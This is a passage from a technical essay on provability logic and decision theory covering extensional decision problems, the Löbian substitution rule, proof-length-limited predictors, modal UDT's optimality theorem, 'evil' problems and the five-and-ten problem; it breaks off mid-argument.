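Most predictors put the agent inside a box, so the tautology argument does not apply to them. The substitution rule from *A primer on provability logic* does apply: if GL proves A ↔ B, it also proves P(A) ↔ P(B). This rule is similar to extensionality, except that it requires A and B to be provably equivalent, not just equivalent.

The form of the rule inside GL shows the difference exactly. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, take it from the logician Per Lindström:

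□⁺(*a* ↔ *b*) → (P(*a*) ↔ P(*b*))

Here □⁺X abbreviates X ∧ □X, meaning that X is true and provable. GL proves this formula for every P. Replacing □⁺(*a* ↔ *b*) with plain *a* ↔ *b* turns it into the extensionality formula, which GL proves only for some P.

The proof follows the way P is built up from smaller formulas. If P(*a*) is just *a*, the conclusion is *a* ↔ *b*, which is part of the premise. If P joins smaller formulas with "and", "or" or "not", equivalent parts make equivalent wholes. That leaves the case of a predictor, in which P(*a*) is □Q(*a*) and the result already holds for the smaller formula Q:

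1. GL proves □⁺(*a* ↔ *b*) → (Q(*a*) ↔ Q(*b*)). Since this is a theorem, one may put a box in front of it.
2. Distributing that box over the implication gives □□⁺(*a* ↔ *b*) → □(Q(*a*) ↔ Q(*b*)).
3. Whatever is provable is provably provable, so □(*a* ↔ *b*) implies □□⁺(*a* ↔ *b*).
4. Therefore □(*a* ↔ *b*) implies □(Q(*a*) ↔ Q(*b*)), and distributing the box again gives □Q(*a*) ↔ □Q(*b*).

The rule in step 1, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the Generalization Rule, applies only to theorems. GL does not have A → □A as a general principle, since that would mean every true sentence has a proof. If we know only that *a* ↔ *b* is true, we can conclude that Q(*a*) ↔ Q(*b*) in the simplest cases, but we cannot put this equivalence inside a box.

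Suppose that PA proves A ↔ B. Then it also proves □(A ↔ B), which completes the premise, and so it proves P(A) ↔ P(B). Because PA is sound, the two agents get the same outcome. Barasz and colleagues prove this for arbitrary sentences of arithmetic, so A and B need not be formulas of GL. The result doesn't depend on how the two agents reach their actions or how hard it is to prove those actions equal. For example, in Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, no modal environment can reward A() and A2() differently if PA proves that they return the same value.

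The result also completes the definition of a decision theory's outcome. The circular equations may have several solutions, but these are provably equivalent, so P gives them all the same outcome.

### Two agents that both act

Let P(*a*) be □*a*, so that an agent earns the reward exactly when PA proves that it acts. Compare two agents:

- The constant agent always acts. Its formula is ⊤.
- The consistency agent acts if and only if PA is consistent. Its formula is ¬□⊥, as it was for G().

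Both agents act, but PA proves ⊤ and does not prove ¬□⊥, so only the constant agent earns the reward.

Putting the two agents into the extensionality formula gives

(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥).

The left side simplifies to ¬□⊥, because "⊤ ↔ X" is equivalent to X. The right side simplifies to □¬□⊥, because □⊤ is provable. The formula is then ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, which means "if PA is consistent, then PA proves its own consistency". This is false, so GL cannot prove it, and P is not extensional.

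The consistency agent may look contrived, but a simple decision theory produces it. Consider two theories that face this P:

- The cautious theory acts only if PA proves that it will earn the reward, so T(*u*) is □*u*.
- The bold theory acts unless PA proves that it will not earn the reward, so T(*u*) is ¬□¬*u*.

For the cautious theory, the equations give A ↔ □□A. PA proves □A → □□A, so it also proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A, so the cautious theory acts and earns the reward.

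For the bold theory, the equations give B ↔ ¬□¬□B. A proof of ¬□B would show that some sentence is unprovable, which PA cannot prove unless it is inconsistent. One can formalize this reasoning in PA, so PA proves that □¬□B is equivalent to □⊥, and therefore that B is equivalent to ¬□⊥. The bold theory is the consistency agent in this problem. It acts and earns nothing. Both theories deliberate about the same universe and take the same action in it, but PA can prove only what the cautious theory does.

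### The predictor's own proof system

A stronger predictor, one that relies on PA+1, would have rewarded both agents. Barasz and colleagues use a tower of systems in which PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Since ¬□⊥ is an axiom of PA+1, that system proves that the constant agent and the consistency agent are equal.

GL can also express this predictor. PA+1 proves X exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → X, so "PA+1 proves that the agent acts" becomes □(¬□⊥ → *a*). This formula holds whether *a* is ⊤ or ¬□⊥.

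The original PA predictor still distinguishes the two agents, even though the stronger system PA+1 proves that they act alike. PA+1 also proves that this predictor rewards only one of them. PA proves □¬□⊥ → □⊥, a formalized version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so PA+1, which has the axiom ¬□⊥, proves ¬□¬□⊥. For a predictor of this kind, what matters is whether its own proof system proves the agents equal.

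Every predictor in the tower, however high, fails to reward some agent that acts. An agent that acts if and only if PA+1 is consistent does act, but PA+1 cannot prove this, so the PA+1 predictor gives it nothing. PA+2 can prove that this agent acts, but the PA+2 predictor fails in the same way with an agent that acts if and only if PA+2 is consistent.

Those agents keep the same formula whichever predictor they face. An agent that reasons about its universe can behave differently when the predictor is replaced, because the predictor is part of that universe. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers a version of updateless decision theory that searches for proofs and moves to a stronger proof system each time a search fails. The post describes an environment in which even a predictor using a much stronger system does not predict everything this agent does, and another in which an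 agent that always takes the same action does better than the one that reasons.

A problem can also be extensional when GL cannot prove that it is. Let P(*a*) be □□⊥ ∧ □*a*, which rewards predictable agents only if PA proves its own inconsistency. PA is sound, so it does not prove this, and no agent earns the reward. All agents therefore get the same outcome, and P is extensional. But a proof in GL would have to cover the constant agent and the consistency agent, for which the extensionality formula simplifies to □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove that formula only if it proved □⊥, which it does not, because □⊥ is false.

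### Programs that halt

None of these examples would work with ordinary programs that take no input and eventually stop. If such a program returns 1, a record of each step of its run amounts to a proof that it returns 1. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) relies on the general fact that PA proves the output of any computable function on any particular input. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats a successful simulation as a concrete proof of the simulated program's behaviour.

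Suppose A() and B() both stop and return 1. PA proves A() = 1 and B() = 1, so it proves A() = B(), and the substitution rule gives them the same outcome in every modal problem. Programs that stop therefore act alike exactly when PA proves that they do. For these programs, even the problem that rewards an agent when PA proves that it acts is extensional.

This argument doesn't apply to G() because G() consults an oracle. Written as an ordinary program, G() would have to search through the infinitely many PA proofs for a proof of "G() = 1". No such proof exists, so it would run forever.

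For agents and predictors without oracles, the gap between acting alike and provably acting alike can return if the predictor can read only proofs of limited length, or if it must predict what the agent does on infinitely many possible inputs.

### Predictors with a limit on proof length

G() becomes an ordinary program if we limit the length of the proofs it searches. Let G*ₖ*() search all PA proofs of at most *k* characters for a proof of "G*ₖ*() = 1", then return 2 if it finds one and 1 if it does not. If it found one, it would return 2, so PA would have proved a false statement. PA is sound, so the search fails and G*ₖ*() returns 1.

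PA proves that G*ₖ*() = 1, since the program halts, but every such proof is longer than *k* characters. A predictor that only checks proofs of at most *k* characters therefore gives G*ₖ*() nothing. It rewards a program that immediately returns 1, provided the very short proof of this fits within *k* characters. The two programs therefore earn different amounts, even though PA proves them equal. A predictor with a high enough limit would reward both. The most obvious proof about G*ₖ*() retraces its whole search, which would take an astronomical number of steps even for moderate *k*, though there may be shorter proofs.

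Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give a simpler example of a limit that hides a plain fact. Their program CUPOD(*k*), short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent whose source code it can read. It defects if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot, a program that always defects, because ten characters are too few to prove that DefectBot will defect. CUPOD(10⁹) finds a proof and defects. A billion characters would fill about 200,000 pages, and Critch and colleagues think a hardworking undergraduate could write the proof out by hand.

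With the payoffs used earlier, DefectBot earns 3 against CUPOD(10) and 1 against CUPOD(10⁹). But even CUPOD(10⁹) can miss proofs that are too long. Suppose a program defects if a certain calculation outputs 0, and the calculation does output 0, but no proof of this fits into a billion characters. Unless some other short proof shows that the program defects, CUPOD(10⁹) will cooperate with it. The program then earns 3, while DefectBot earns 1, even though PA proves that both defect.

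The substitution rule still holds in a weaker form. If a proof that A() = B() takes *c* characters, then a proof that A() = 1 in *k* characters extends to a proof that B() = 1 in roughly *k* + *c*. A predictor that proves A() = 1 will therefore also prove B() = 1, if its proof limit allows for the extra length. Critch's 2016 paper defines a class of "fair" programs whose proof limit increases with the length of the opponent's source code. This allows longer proofs about opponents with longer source code, but a short program can take a very long time to run, and a proof about it may be correspondingly long.

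Proof length also depends on notation. Critch measures it in characters, writes numbers in binary and lets proofs define abbreviations, so a very large number has to be written out only once. A predictor with the same length limit but no abbreviations might miss proofs that Critch's system would find, and therefore withhold a reward from an agent whose behaviour is no harder to understand.

The order in which a search finds proofs can also matter. MIRI describes an agent that looks for short proofs first and acts on the one it finds. Replacing its universe with one that is provably the same in function but harder to predict can change which proof is shortest, and therefore the action. The agent then treats provably equal universes differently, whereas a bounded predictor does this with provably equal agents.

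### Agreement on infinitely many inputs

Suppose an agent observes a number *n* before it acts. F always takes one box. E checks whether *n* codes a PA proof of ⊥, and takes both boxes if it does and one box otherwise. Checking a proof is mechanical, so E always halts. PA is consistent, so no number codes such a proof, and E always takes one box too.

For each *n*, PA proves that E takes one box, since the proof only has to check that one number. But the statement that E takes one box for *every* *n* is equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove. A predictor that fills the second box only if PA proves "the agent takes one box whatever it observes" therefore fills it for F and leaves it empty for E, even though the two agents have the same policy and both are programs that always halt.

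A predictor that only checks the agent's action for one *n*, or for a fixed finite list of numbers, cannot distinguish them. Barasz and colleagues prove a similar result for games between programs. They call two programs behaviourally equivalent if, for each opponent, PA proves that the two act alike against it, possibly with a different proof for each opponent. Their modal agents base their actions only on what is provable about how the opponent treats them and a fixed list of simpler programs. Such an agent needs only finitely many of those proofs, so by the substitution argument it treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike.

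If *n* is the code number of an opponent and taking one box stands for cooperating, F and E become two behaviourally equivalent programs. No modal agent can reward one and punish the other. A program that requires a single proof covering all opponents could do so, but it would need the quantifier "for every opponent", which GL lacks. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether there is a tractable way to study agents that use quantifiers as well as box operators.

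### Environments that read the source text

The environment that gives 10 utility for source code under a hundred characters can assign different utilities to agents that no predictor could tell apart by their actions. Adding enough comments to a short program lowers its utility by 10, even though PA easily proves that the comments do not affect its output.

CliqueBot does something similar in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Critch points out that it would defect against a copy of itself that had one added comment or had been translated from Python into C++. Barasz and colleagues conclude that CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with itself but not with a rewritten version that is provably equivalent.

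Duclaux and colleagues define each player's utility in such games from the two programs' actions, so the payoff table never refers to source code. But each player's environment includes its opponent. A copy of CliqueBot cooperates with CliqueBot and earns 2. A program that always cooperates earns 0 against CliqueBot, because CliqueBot defects against it. PA proves that both the copy and the program that always cooperates will cooperate with CliqueBot, so neither a player's action nor a proof about it determines what the player earns.

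Even two carefully designed programs can differ in this way. FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. JustBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. Barasz and colleagues show that the two are behaviourally equivalent, so no modal agent can exploit JustBot, just as none can exploit FairBot. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit JustBot. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it, while the program defects against JustBot.

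An environment can depend on how an agent is written without using anything as crude as its length. Logicians call an operation on sentences *extensional* if it turns provably equivalent sentences into provably equivalent sentences. This is a weaker requirement than extensionality for decision problems, and every modal problem meets it. Kurahashi and Visser (2025), in *Extensional Independence*, prove that operations of one natural kind cannot be extensional. These are formulas ρ that assign to each sentence φ an *independent* sentence ρ(φ), meaning that PA + φ, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute ρ(φ).

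Their argument turns any such ρ into an environment that distinguishes provably equal agents. Let the environment reward an agent if ρ holds of the sentence "the agent acts". The diagonal lemma supplies two agents, φ₀ and φ₁, for which PA proves φ₀ ↔ ρ(φ₀) and φ₁ ↔ ¬ρ(φ₁). Then:

1. From φ₀, PA can derive ρ(φ₀). If PA + φ₀ were consistent, this would contradict independence, so PA proves ¬φ₀.
2. From φ₁, PA can derive ¬ρ(φ₁), so for the same reason PA proves ¬φ₁.
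3. PA therefore proves that neither agent acts, and so that φ₀ ↔ φ₁.
4. But ρ(φ₀) is false, because it is equivalent to φ₀, while ρ(φ₁) is true, because it is equivalent to ¬φ₁. Only φ₁ earns the reward.

Kurahashi and Visser also construct a ρ that assigns provably equivalent sentences to any provably equivalent φ and ψ that PA does not refute. With that formula, the environment can distinguish two provably equal agents only if PA proves that neither acts.

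The table lists which relation each environment respects. "Yes" means that any two agents related in that way earn the same utility, and "provably" refers to proofs in PA.

| Environment | Same source code | Provably the same action | The same action in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent and uses only its output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewards the agent if PA proves that it acts; agents may use an oracle | Yes | Yes | No |
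| Rewards the agent if PA+1 proves that it acts; agents may use an oracle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rewards the agent if PA proves that it acts; agents are halting programs without input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewards the agent if PA proves that it acts in at most *k* characters | Yes | No | No |
| Rewards the agent if PA proves that it acts on every input | Yes | Only if one proof covers all inputs | No |
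| Rewards the agent if an independent formula ρ holds of "the agent acts" | Yes | No | No |
| Reads the length or wording of the source code | Yes | No | No |

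## What an agent can achieve when it is run and when it is predicted

An environment that only runs the agent attaches a fixed outcome to each action. Some constant agent therefore does as well as any agent can, but the best constant agent varies by problem, so a decision theory has to work out the right action from the problem itself. In 2014 Fallenstein proved that modal updateless decision theory (modal UDT) can do this in every provably extensional problem if it reasons from strong enough axioms. The guarantee fails when the environment predicts the agent instead of running it, and two very simple environments show why.

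### Searching from the best outcome down

Slepnev's halting-oracle agent looks for proofs about what its actions lead to. Writing as cousin_it, he recast it in provability logic, and Fallenstein remarked in a comment that this made it possible to compare updateless agents with the modal agents of the Prisoner's Dilemma in one framework. The procedure is short:

1. Start with the best outcome and work down to the worst.
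2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order. If PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome", take that action and stop.
3. If every search fails, take the first action on the list.

In symbols, the search for action *i* and outcome *j* succeeds if □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) is true. The agent takes the action from the first successful search. It refers to the universe only inside a box (□), so this is a modal decision theory.

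In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent, the search begins with the best outcome on the list, $1,001,000, although it never occurs. A proof of "if I take one box, I get $1,001,000" would amount to a proof that the agent does not take one box. But the agent would respond to it by taking one box, so PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so there is no such proof. For the same reason, PA does not prove "if I take both boxes, I get $1,001,000". The search then moves to $1,000,000. "If I take one box, I get $1,000,000" follows directly from the universe's code, so the agent takes one box.

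Modal UDT needs a halting oracle to run. We can still calculate what it does in any given modal problem, because a computer can determine whether a GL formula without sentence letters is true. *A primer on provability logic* mentions a program that uses this method to calculate how two modal agents play against each other, and it is fast enough to check the examples in the paper by Barasz and colleagues.

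### An axiom for every problem

PA may be too weak to prove what the search needs. One example is the earlier problem that rewards acting if PA is consistent and not acting if PA is inconsistent. Acting earns the reward, but modal UDT does not act, at least if acting comes first on its list of actions.

If PA were inconsistent, every search would succeed, starting with the first, and the agent would act. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that if the agent does not act, PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, an agent that does not act gets no reward. PA therefore proves "if I do not act, I get nothing".

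The agent looks for four implications, and PA can prove only the last, "if I do not act, I get nothing". A proof of "if I act, I earn the reward" would combine with the same argument to prove PA's consistency. A proof of "if I do not act, I earn the reward" would lead the agent not to act and so get nothing, which would make the proved statement false. A proof of "if I act, I get nothing" would also make PA prove a falsehood, since the agent would act and earn the reward. The agent therefore chooses not to act, because that is the only action whose result it can prove, and it gets nothing.

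Adding the consistency of PA as an axiom solves the problem. The resulting theory, PA+1, proves "if I act, I earn the reward" directly from the universe's code, so the first search succeeds and the agent acts.

Fallenstein's theorem generalizes this repair to every provably extensional problem, meaning one for which GL proves that equal actions lead to equal outcomes. For each such problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT searching for proofs in PA+φ gets the best outcome any agent can get.

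The proof starts from the table *f*, which lists the outcome of each constant agent. Let φ be the sentence stating that the constant agent that takes action 1 gets outcome *f*(1), the one that takes action 2 gets *f*(2), and so on. This sentence is true by the definition of *f*, though *f* may be hard to find. Let *j* be the best outcome in the table and *i* the first action that leads to *j*.

1. PA+φ proves "if I take *i*, I get *j*". An agent that takes *i* does the same thing as the constant agent for *i*, so by provable extensionality it gets the same outcome, and φ states that this outcome is *j*.
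2. The search therefore stops at this pair, if it has not stopped already.
3. Suppose it stopped earlier, at an action *i*′ and an outcome *j*′. The agent then takes *i*′. Since PA+φ proves only true sentences, the agent really does get *j*′.
4. The search goes through the outcomes from best to worst, so *j*′ is at least as good as *j*. No agent can do better than *j*, so modal UDT does as well as possible.

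Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had earlier proved a more complicated version for agents with a limit on proof length.

The theorem needs a proof even though φ gives the agent a table of outcomes from which to pick the best, because a proof-based agent might also prove strange things about itself and act on those. Steps 3 and 4 show that this does no harm when the agent searches from the best outcome down and its axioms are true.

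Paul Christiano suggested a version that assumes less, and *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves it. For any modal decision theory T, if φ is true and PA+φ proves which action T takes in the problem and which outcome T gets, then modal UDT with PA+φ does at least as well as T. The agent now needs only the row of the table that T uses. Provable extensionality turns "T takes this action and gets this outcome" into "if I take this action, I get this outcome", so the search stops at that pair or at an earlier one.

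Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then noticed that nobody has to design a special axiom for each problem. Every GL formula without letters is provably equivalent to some combination of sentences of the form □ⁿ⊥ (⊥ with *n* boxes in front), joined by "and", "or" and "not". The sentence ¬□ⁿ⊥ implies that □ⁿ⊥ and all shorter sentences of this form are false, so when *n* is large enough, it determines the truth value of the whole formula. The sentence φ in the theorem is a formula of this kind, so ¬□ⁿ⊥ implies it for every sufficiently large *n*.

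Adding ¬□ⁿ⊥ to PA gives the system PA+*n* from the tower of consistency axioms. So for each provably extensional problem, modal UDT is optimal if it uses PA+*n* with a large enough *n*. According to a note under the post, the result should also hold for a variant of modal UDT that first takes any action it can prove it will not take.

### Problems built against a theory

The value of *n* depends on the problem, and no single value is large enough for all problems. There is also no cleverer theory that works for all of them without extra axioms. The forum user drnickbone gave the argument in words, and Fallenstein turned it into a theorem of provability logic.

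Take any modal decision theory T and build a problem that rewards an agent for doing something different from T. With two actions and two outcomes, the problem is

P(*a*) = ¬(*a* ↔ B),

where B means "T acts when it faces this very problem". With more outcomes, the agent gets the best one if its action differs from T's and the second-best if the two actions agree. Forum users call these problems "evil".

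The definition looks circular because B describes what T does in a problem that mentions B, but the fixed point theorem guarantees a sentence B that satisfies B ↔ T(¬(B ↔ B)). This fixed point is unusually simple because ¬(B ↔ B) is a contradiction, so B just describes what T does in a universe that never gives the reward.

Let T face P, and let A be the sentence "T acts". The definition of a decision theory's action gives A ↔ T(¬(A ↔ B)). B satisfies the same equation, and any two solutions are provably equivalent, so PA proves A ↔ B. T therefore does what B describes and misses the reward, whereas the constant agent that takes the opposite action gets it.

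P never examines the agent's code, so it can't be called unfair to T on those grounds. The agent's letter *a* occurs only outside boxes, so P is provably extensional and Fallenstein's optimality theorem applies to it.

Modal UDT shows how both theorems can be true. Suppose it uses PA and acting comes first on its list. We find B by checking what it does in a universe where it never gets a reward.

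- "If I act, I earn the reward" would mean that the agent does not act. A proof of it would make the agent act, so there is no proof.
- "If I do not act, I earn the reward" would mean that the agent acts. A proof of it would make the agent refrain, so again there is no proof.
- "If I act, I get nothing" is trivially provable, so the agent acts.

B is therefore true, and the evil problem rewards agents that do not act. PA+2 can prove B, but PA cannot, because a proof in PA would make the second search succeed. If PA proved B, it would also prove □B. By the agent's rule, B and □B can both be true only if the first search succeeded, which requires □¬B. PA would then prove that it proves both B and ¬B, and so it would prove □⊥. PA+2 has the axiom ¬□□⊥, which rules this out. It can therefore prove that PA has no proof of B, that the second search fails, and that the agent acts.

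Modal UDT with PA+2 can therefore prove that not acting earns the reward, so it wins the problem that the version with PA loses. It loses its own evil problem, which the version with PA+4 wins, and the pattern continues for stronger systems. For each problem, modal UDT with PA+*n* wins if *n* is large enough, but no single *n* is enough for all of them.

An agent that randomises by tossing a coin hidden from the universe can still be put at a disadvantage, even though no fixed action is then certain to differ from its own. In a version drnickbone had already given for this case, the agent may take one of ten boxes. The predictor works out how likely a follower of T is to take each box and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one, or in the lowest-numbered of these if several are tied. A follower of T can do no better than take each box with probability one tenth. All ten boxes are then tied,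 so the predictor puts the money in box 1, and the follower wins it one time in ten, for an average of $100,000. Anyone else who works this through takes box 1 and gets the full million. With a thousand boxes, the follower's chance falls to one in a thousand.

The argument doesn't depend on provability logic either. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) applies it to an arbitrary decision theory called XDT. An agent may take one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise. If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while an agent that takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If XDT permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while other agents can get $1,000. If XDT permits both, the opaque box is empty, and a follower who takes it does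 worse than an agent that reliably takes the transparent one.

Skalse points out that common objections to Newcomb's problem don't apply here. Someone can fill the boxes without knowing who will play, because they only need to compute what XDT recommends, not predict the player. That computation must be possible if anyone is to follow XDT. All players also find the same contents in the boxes, so a defender of CDT can't say, as they can in Newcomb's problem, that the predictor offers better options to people who take one box.

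### Does the winner just know more?

One reply to Skalse's argument is that the players do not face the same problem, because they know different things. Skalse distinguishes three ways two decision situations can be equivalent. They are physically equivalent if they have the same states, actions and consequences, experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things beforehand, and epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probabilities to everything. A player who knows that it follows XDT will have different beliefs about the boxes, given each action, from a player who follows another theory. Their situations are physically and experientially equivalent, but not epistemically equivalent.

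If a fair comparison requires epistemic equivalence, XDT has not done worse than any agent it can be fairly compared with. But this standard would also rule out many comparisons in Newcomb's problem. Two players who know that they follow different theories can each predict their own choice and infer from it what the predictor put in the second box, so their beliefs differ too. Most writers still want to compare them.

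In the modal version, the difference in knowledge can be stated exactly. For T in its own evil problem, PA proves A ↔ B, so it proves "I get nothing" before T has settled on an action. PA does not prove this about the constant agent that wins. Both agents face the same formula P and can be studied with the same axioms, but "I" refers to a different sentence for each.

A commenter on Fallenstein's post raised a related objection about computation. To beat an updateless agent in such a problem, a CDT agent has to work out what the updateless agent does and then respond, so it has to think for strictly longer. The commenter found it unsurprising that an agent with more time does better, and argued that the updateless agent can do equally well once someone tells it what its competitor decides.

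The objection is right for some pairs of agents. Modal UDT loses a problem with PA that it wins with PA+2, so it lost because it lacked a theorem, not because of how it chooses. Christiano's version of the optimality result also supports the objection, since it guarantees that modal UDT matches any modal competitor once modal UDT's axioms settle what that competitor does and what utility it gets.

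But in the evil problem against modal UDT with PA, the agent that never acts earns the reward without proving anything. One could say that its designer did the thinking, or that it was lucky. Either way, the objection is about how someone picked the winning agent, and the agent has no advantage in computation.

The commenter noticed in a follow-up that the proposed remedy also fails in general. In one counterexample, a predictor simulates an updateless agent that has just learned that a CDT agent would take both boxes, and puts $1,000,000 in the second box if the simulated agent takes one box. The real updateless agent then learns the same thing. It is in exactly the simulated agent's position, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while the CDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000.

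This does not contradict Christiano's version of the theorem, which requires the agent to prove its competitor's outcome as well as its action. The updateless agent knows that the CDT agent takes both boxes, but the CDT agent's earnings depend on the simulation. If the updateless agent could prove that the CDT agent gets $1,001,000, it would take both boxes itself. The simulated agent would have done the same, so the second box would be empty and the proof's conclusion would be false. No sound system that the agent relies on can therefore contain this proof.

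The objection therefore explains each defeat as the loser's failure to prove some theorem. But it does not restore a theory that is best everywhere, because any axiom that supplies the missing theorem creates a different theory with a missing theorem of its own.

Another reply to Skalse's argument is that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, because a theory that recommended the opaque one would leave its followers with nothing. Skalse finds this plausible but awkward. The player who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 has surely not made a mistake, so the right action would depend on which theory the player follows. Skalse suspects that the reply is equivalent to claiming that the two players face different problems.

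The reply compares what XDT earns with what it would have earned if XDT itself had been different, whereas the optimality theorem compares XDT with other agents. *Third-person counterfactuals* makes this distinction for modal UDT, where the theorem concerns whether another agent would have done better, not whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. Compared with what it would have earned by acting differently, T loses nothing in its evil problem, because if T had acted differently, B would have been different too, and T would still have missed the reward.

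### Two universes that pay for predictions

In all the problems so far, the universe runs the agent. Patrick LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, asked whether the optimality theorem survives if the universe predicts the agent instead, and found two universes that show it does not:

- The first pays the reward if and only if PA proves that the agent acts, □*a*.
- The second pays the reward if and only if PA proves that the agent does not act, □¬*a*.

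An agent that always acts wins the first universe, and one that never acts wins the second. LaVictoire proved that no modal decision theory acts in the first, refrains in the second and collects both rewards, even though a decision theory can respond to the universe it faces.

The proof rests on what a modal decision theory T would do if PA were inconsistent. Every boxed formula would then be true. T learns about its universe only through boxed formulas, and with all of them true, nothing distinguishes one universe from another. T would take the same action in both. PA can carry out this reasoning. If *a*₁ means "T acts in the first universe" and *a*₂ means "T acts in the second", PA proves

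□⊥ → (*a*₁ ↔ *a*₂).

Now suppose T wins both universes.

1. Because T wins the first, PA proves *a*₁. Because T wins the second, PA proves ¬*a*₂.
2. PA therefore proves that T takes different actions in the two universes.
3. PA also proves that T would take the same action in both if PA were inconsistent. Combining the two, PA proves ¬□⊥, its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem a consistent system cannot do this. PA is consistent, so T does not win both.

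The argument requires only that PA cannot prove its own consistency, not that PA is inconsistent. A PA proof about T must therefore also cover the case in which all of T's searches succeed.

Modal UDT is a good test case because it wins in both universes if they run it instead of predicting it. The table is for a version of modal UDT that uses PA and has acting first on its list.

| The universe pays if | Modal UDT | Reward |
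|---|---|---|
| the agent acts | acts | Yes |
| the agent does not act | does not act | Yes |
| PA proves that the agent acts | acts | Yes |
| PA proves that the agent does not act | does not act | No |

In the last row, the agent takes the action that the universe checks for, but PA cannot prove that it will. If PA were inconsistent, the first search would succeed and the agent would act, so a proof that it does not act would prove PA consistent. PA can use this argument to prove "if I do not act, I get nothing". No earlier search succeeds, so the agent finds this proof, does not act, and gets nothing. If not acting came first on the list, the agent would succeed in the last row's universe but fail in the one above it.

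Giving the agent stronger axioms does not help here, although it repaired every loss in a provably extensional problem. A search in PA+*n* is still a search for PA proofs of implications that begin with ¬□ⁿ⊥, so it would still succeed if PA were inconsistent. LaVictoire's argument applies unchanged to the new agent.

Giving the predictor stronger axioms does not help either. A comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* claims that a theory could win both universes if they relied on PA+100, by doing one thing if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. This is mistaken for modal decision theories, because the same proof applies. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove both that the agent acts and that it does not, so the agent would win both universes. PA would prove this too, because an inconsistency is a finite proof that PA can check. A theory that responds only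 to what is provable would in that case act the same way in both universes. But if it won both, PA+100 would prove that it acts differently in them, and hence that PA+100 is consistent, contradicting Gödel's theorem.

The post itself is about the agent that moves to a stronger system after each failed search, so that its later searches can use the fact that the earlier ones failed. LaVictoire had conjectured that a predictor with axioms stronger than any the agent uses could always predict it. The counterexample again relies on a possible inconsistency. PA+100 cannot prove its own consistency. If it were inconsistent, PA would prove that PA+100 predicts an action β. PA could then prove that another action, α, yields 10 in the post's environment, and the agent would take α. PA+100 therefore cannot prove that the agent takes β.

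The post suggests a predictor whose axioms are PA plus every true statement of the form "no number has this property", where a computer can check the property for any given number. The consistency statements in the tower all have this form, so the predictor could use all of them at once. But it would be even less realistic than an agent with a halting oracle, since no program can list its axioms.

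### What the result owes to the modal framework

A universe that predicts through PA proofs rewards the right action only if PA can prove that the agent takes it. Constant agents are predictable but cannot adapt to the universe. A modal decision theory can adapt, but only by using proof searches, and PA cannot prove that these searches fail. To succeed in both of LaVictoire's universes, an agent must adapt to each one and remain predictable in each.

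This difficulty comes at least partly from the modal framework rather than from prediction itself, because a program that can read the universe's text can avoid it. The program compares the text with the two universes, acts if the text matches the first and refrains if it matches the second. The comparison takes a fixed number of mechanical steps, so PA proves the result in each case, and the program gets both rewards. It is not a modal decision theory, because it would act differently in the two universes even if PA were inconsistent.

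Matching texts is a poor general method, since an extra comment in the universe's code would make it fail. A limited proof search works better. The program searches all PA proofs of at most *k* characters for a proof of "the universe pays if and only if PA proves that I act". It acts if it finds one and otherwise refrains. In the first universe, the statement has a short proof based on the universe's code, so the program acts for a reasonable *k*. In the second universe, the statement is false, so the program finds no proof and refrains. Because the search always ends, PA proves what the program does in both universes, and the program wins in both.

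The impossibility therefore applies to agents whose searches have no limit. Part of the difficulty returns if the predictor limits the length of its own proofs, because an agent that searches much further than the predictor can check may take the right action in the second universe and still receive no reward.

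## Imagining a different action without imagining a different agent

If an environment uses an agent only by running it, someone outside can find the utility of each action by substituting constant agents, which always take the same action. An agent inside the environment must instead reason about itself. A proof-based agent derives what would follow if it took each action, although it will take only one. If it can prove that it will not take some action, then the assumption that it does take that action implies every claim, including that its utility will be low. The agent may therefore reject its best option because of a theorem that is true only because the agent does not take that option, and so is irrelevant to the choice.

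### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant use this problem to show how an agent that reasons about its own code can end up with the $5. Their agent and universe are, in outline:

```
def A():
    search for a proof of
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        with x and y from {0, 5, 10} and x > y
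    if the search finds one:
        return 5
    return 10

def U():
    if A() == 10:
        return 10
    if A() == 5:
        return 5
```

U() uses only the agent's output, so *f*(5) = 5 and *f*(10) = 10. A constant agent that returns 10 therefore gets $10. A() seemingly should get $10 too, since it takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that $5 is better.

Suppose the search has no length limit, and let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". PA can carry out the following argument:

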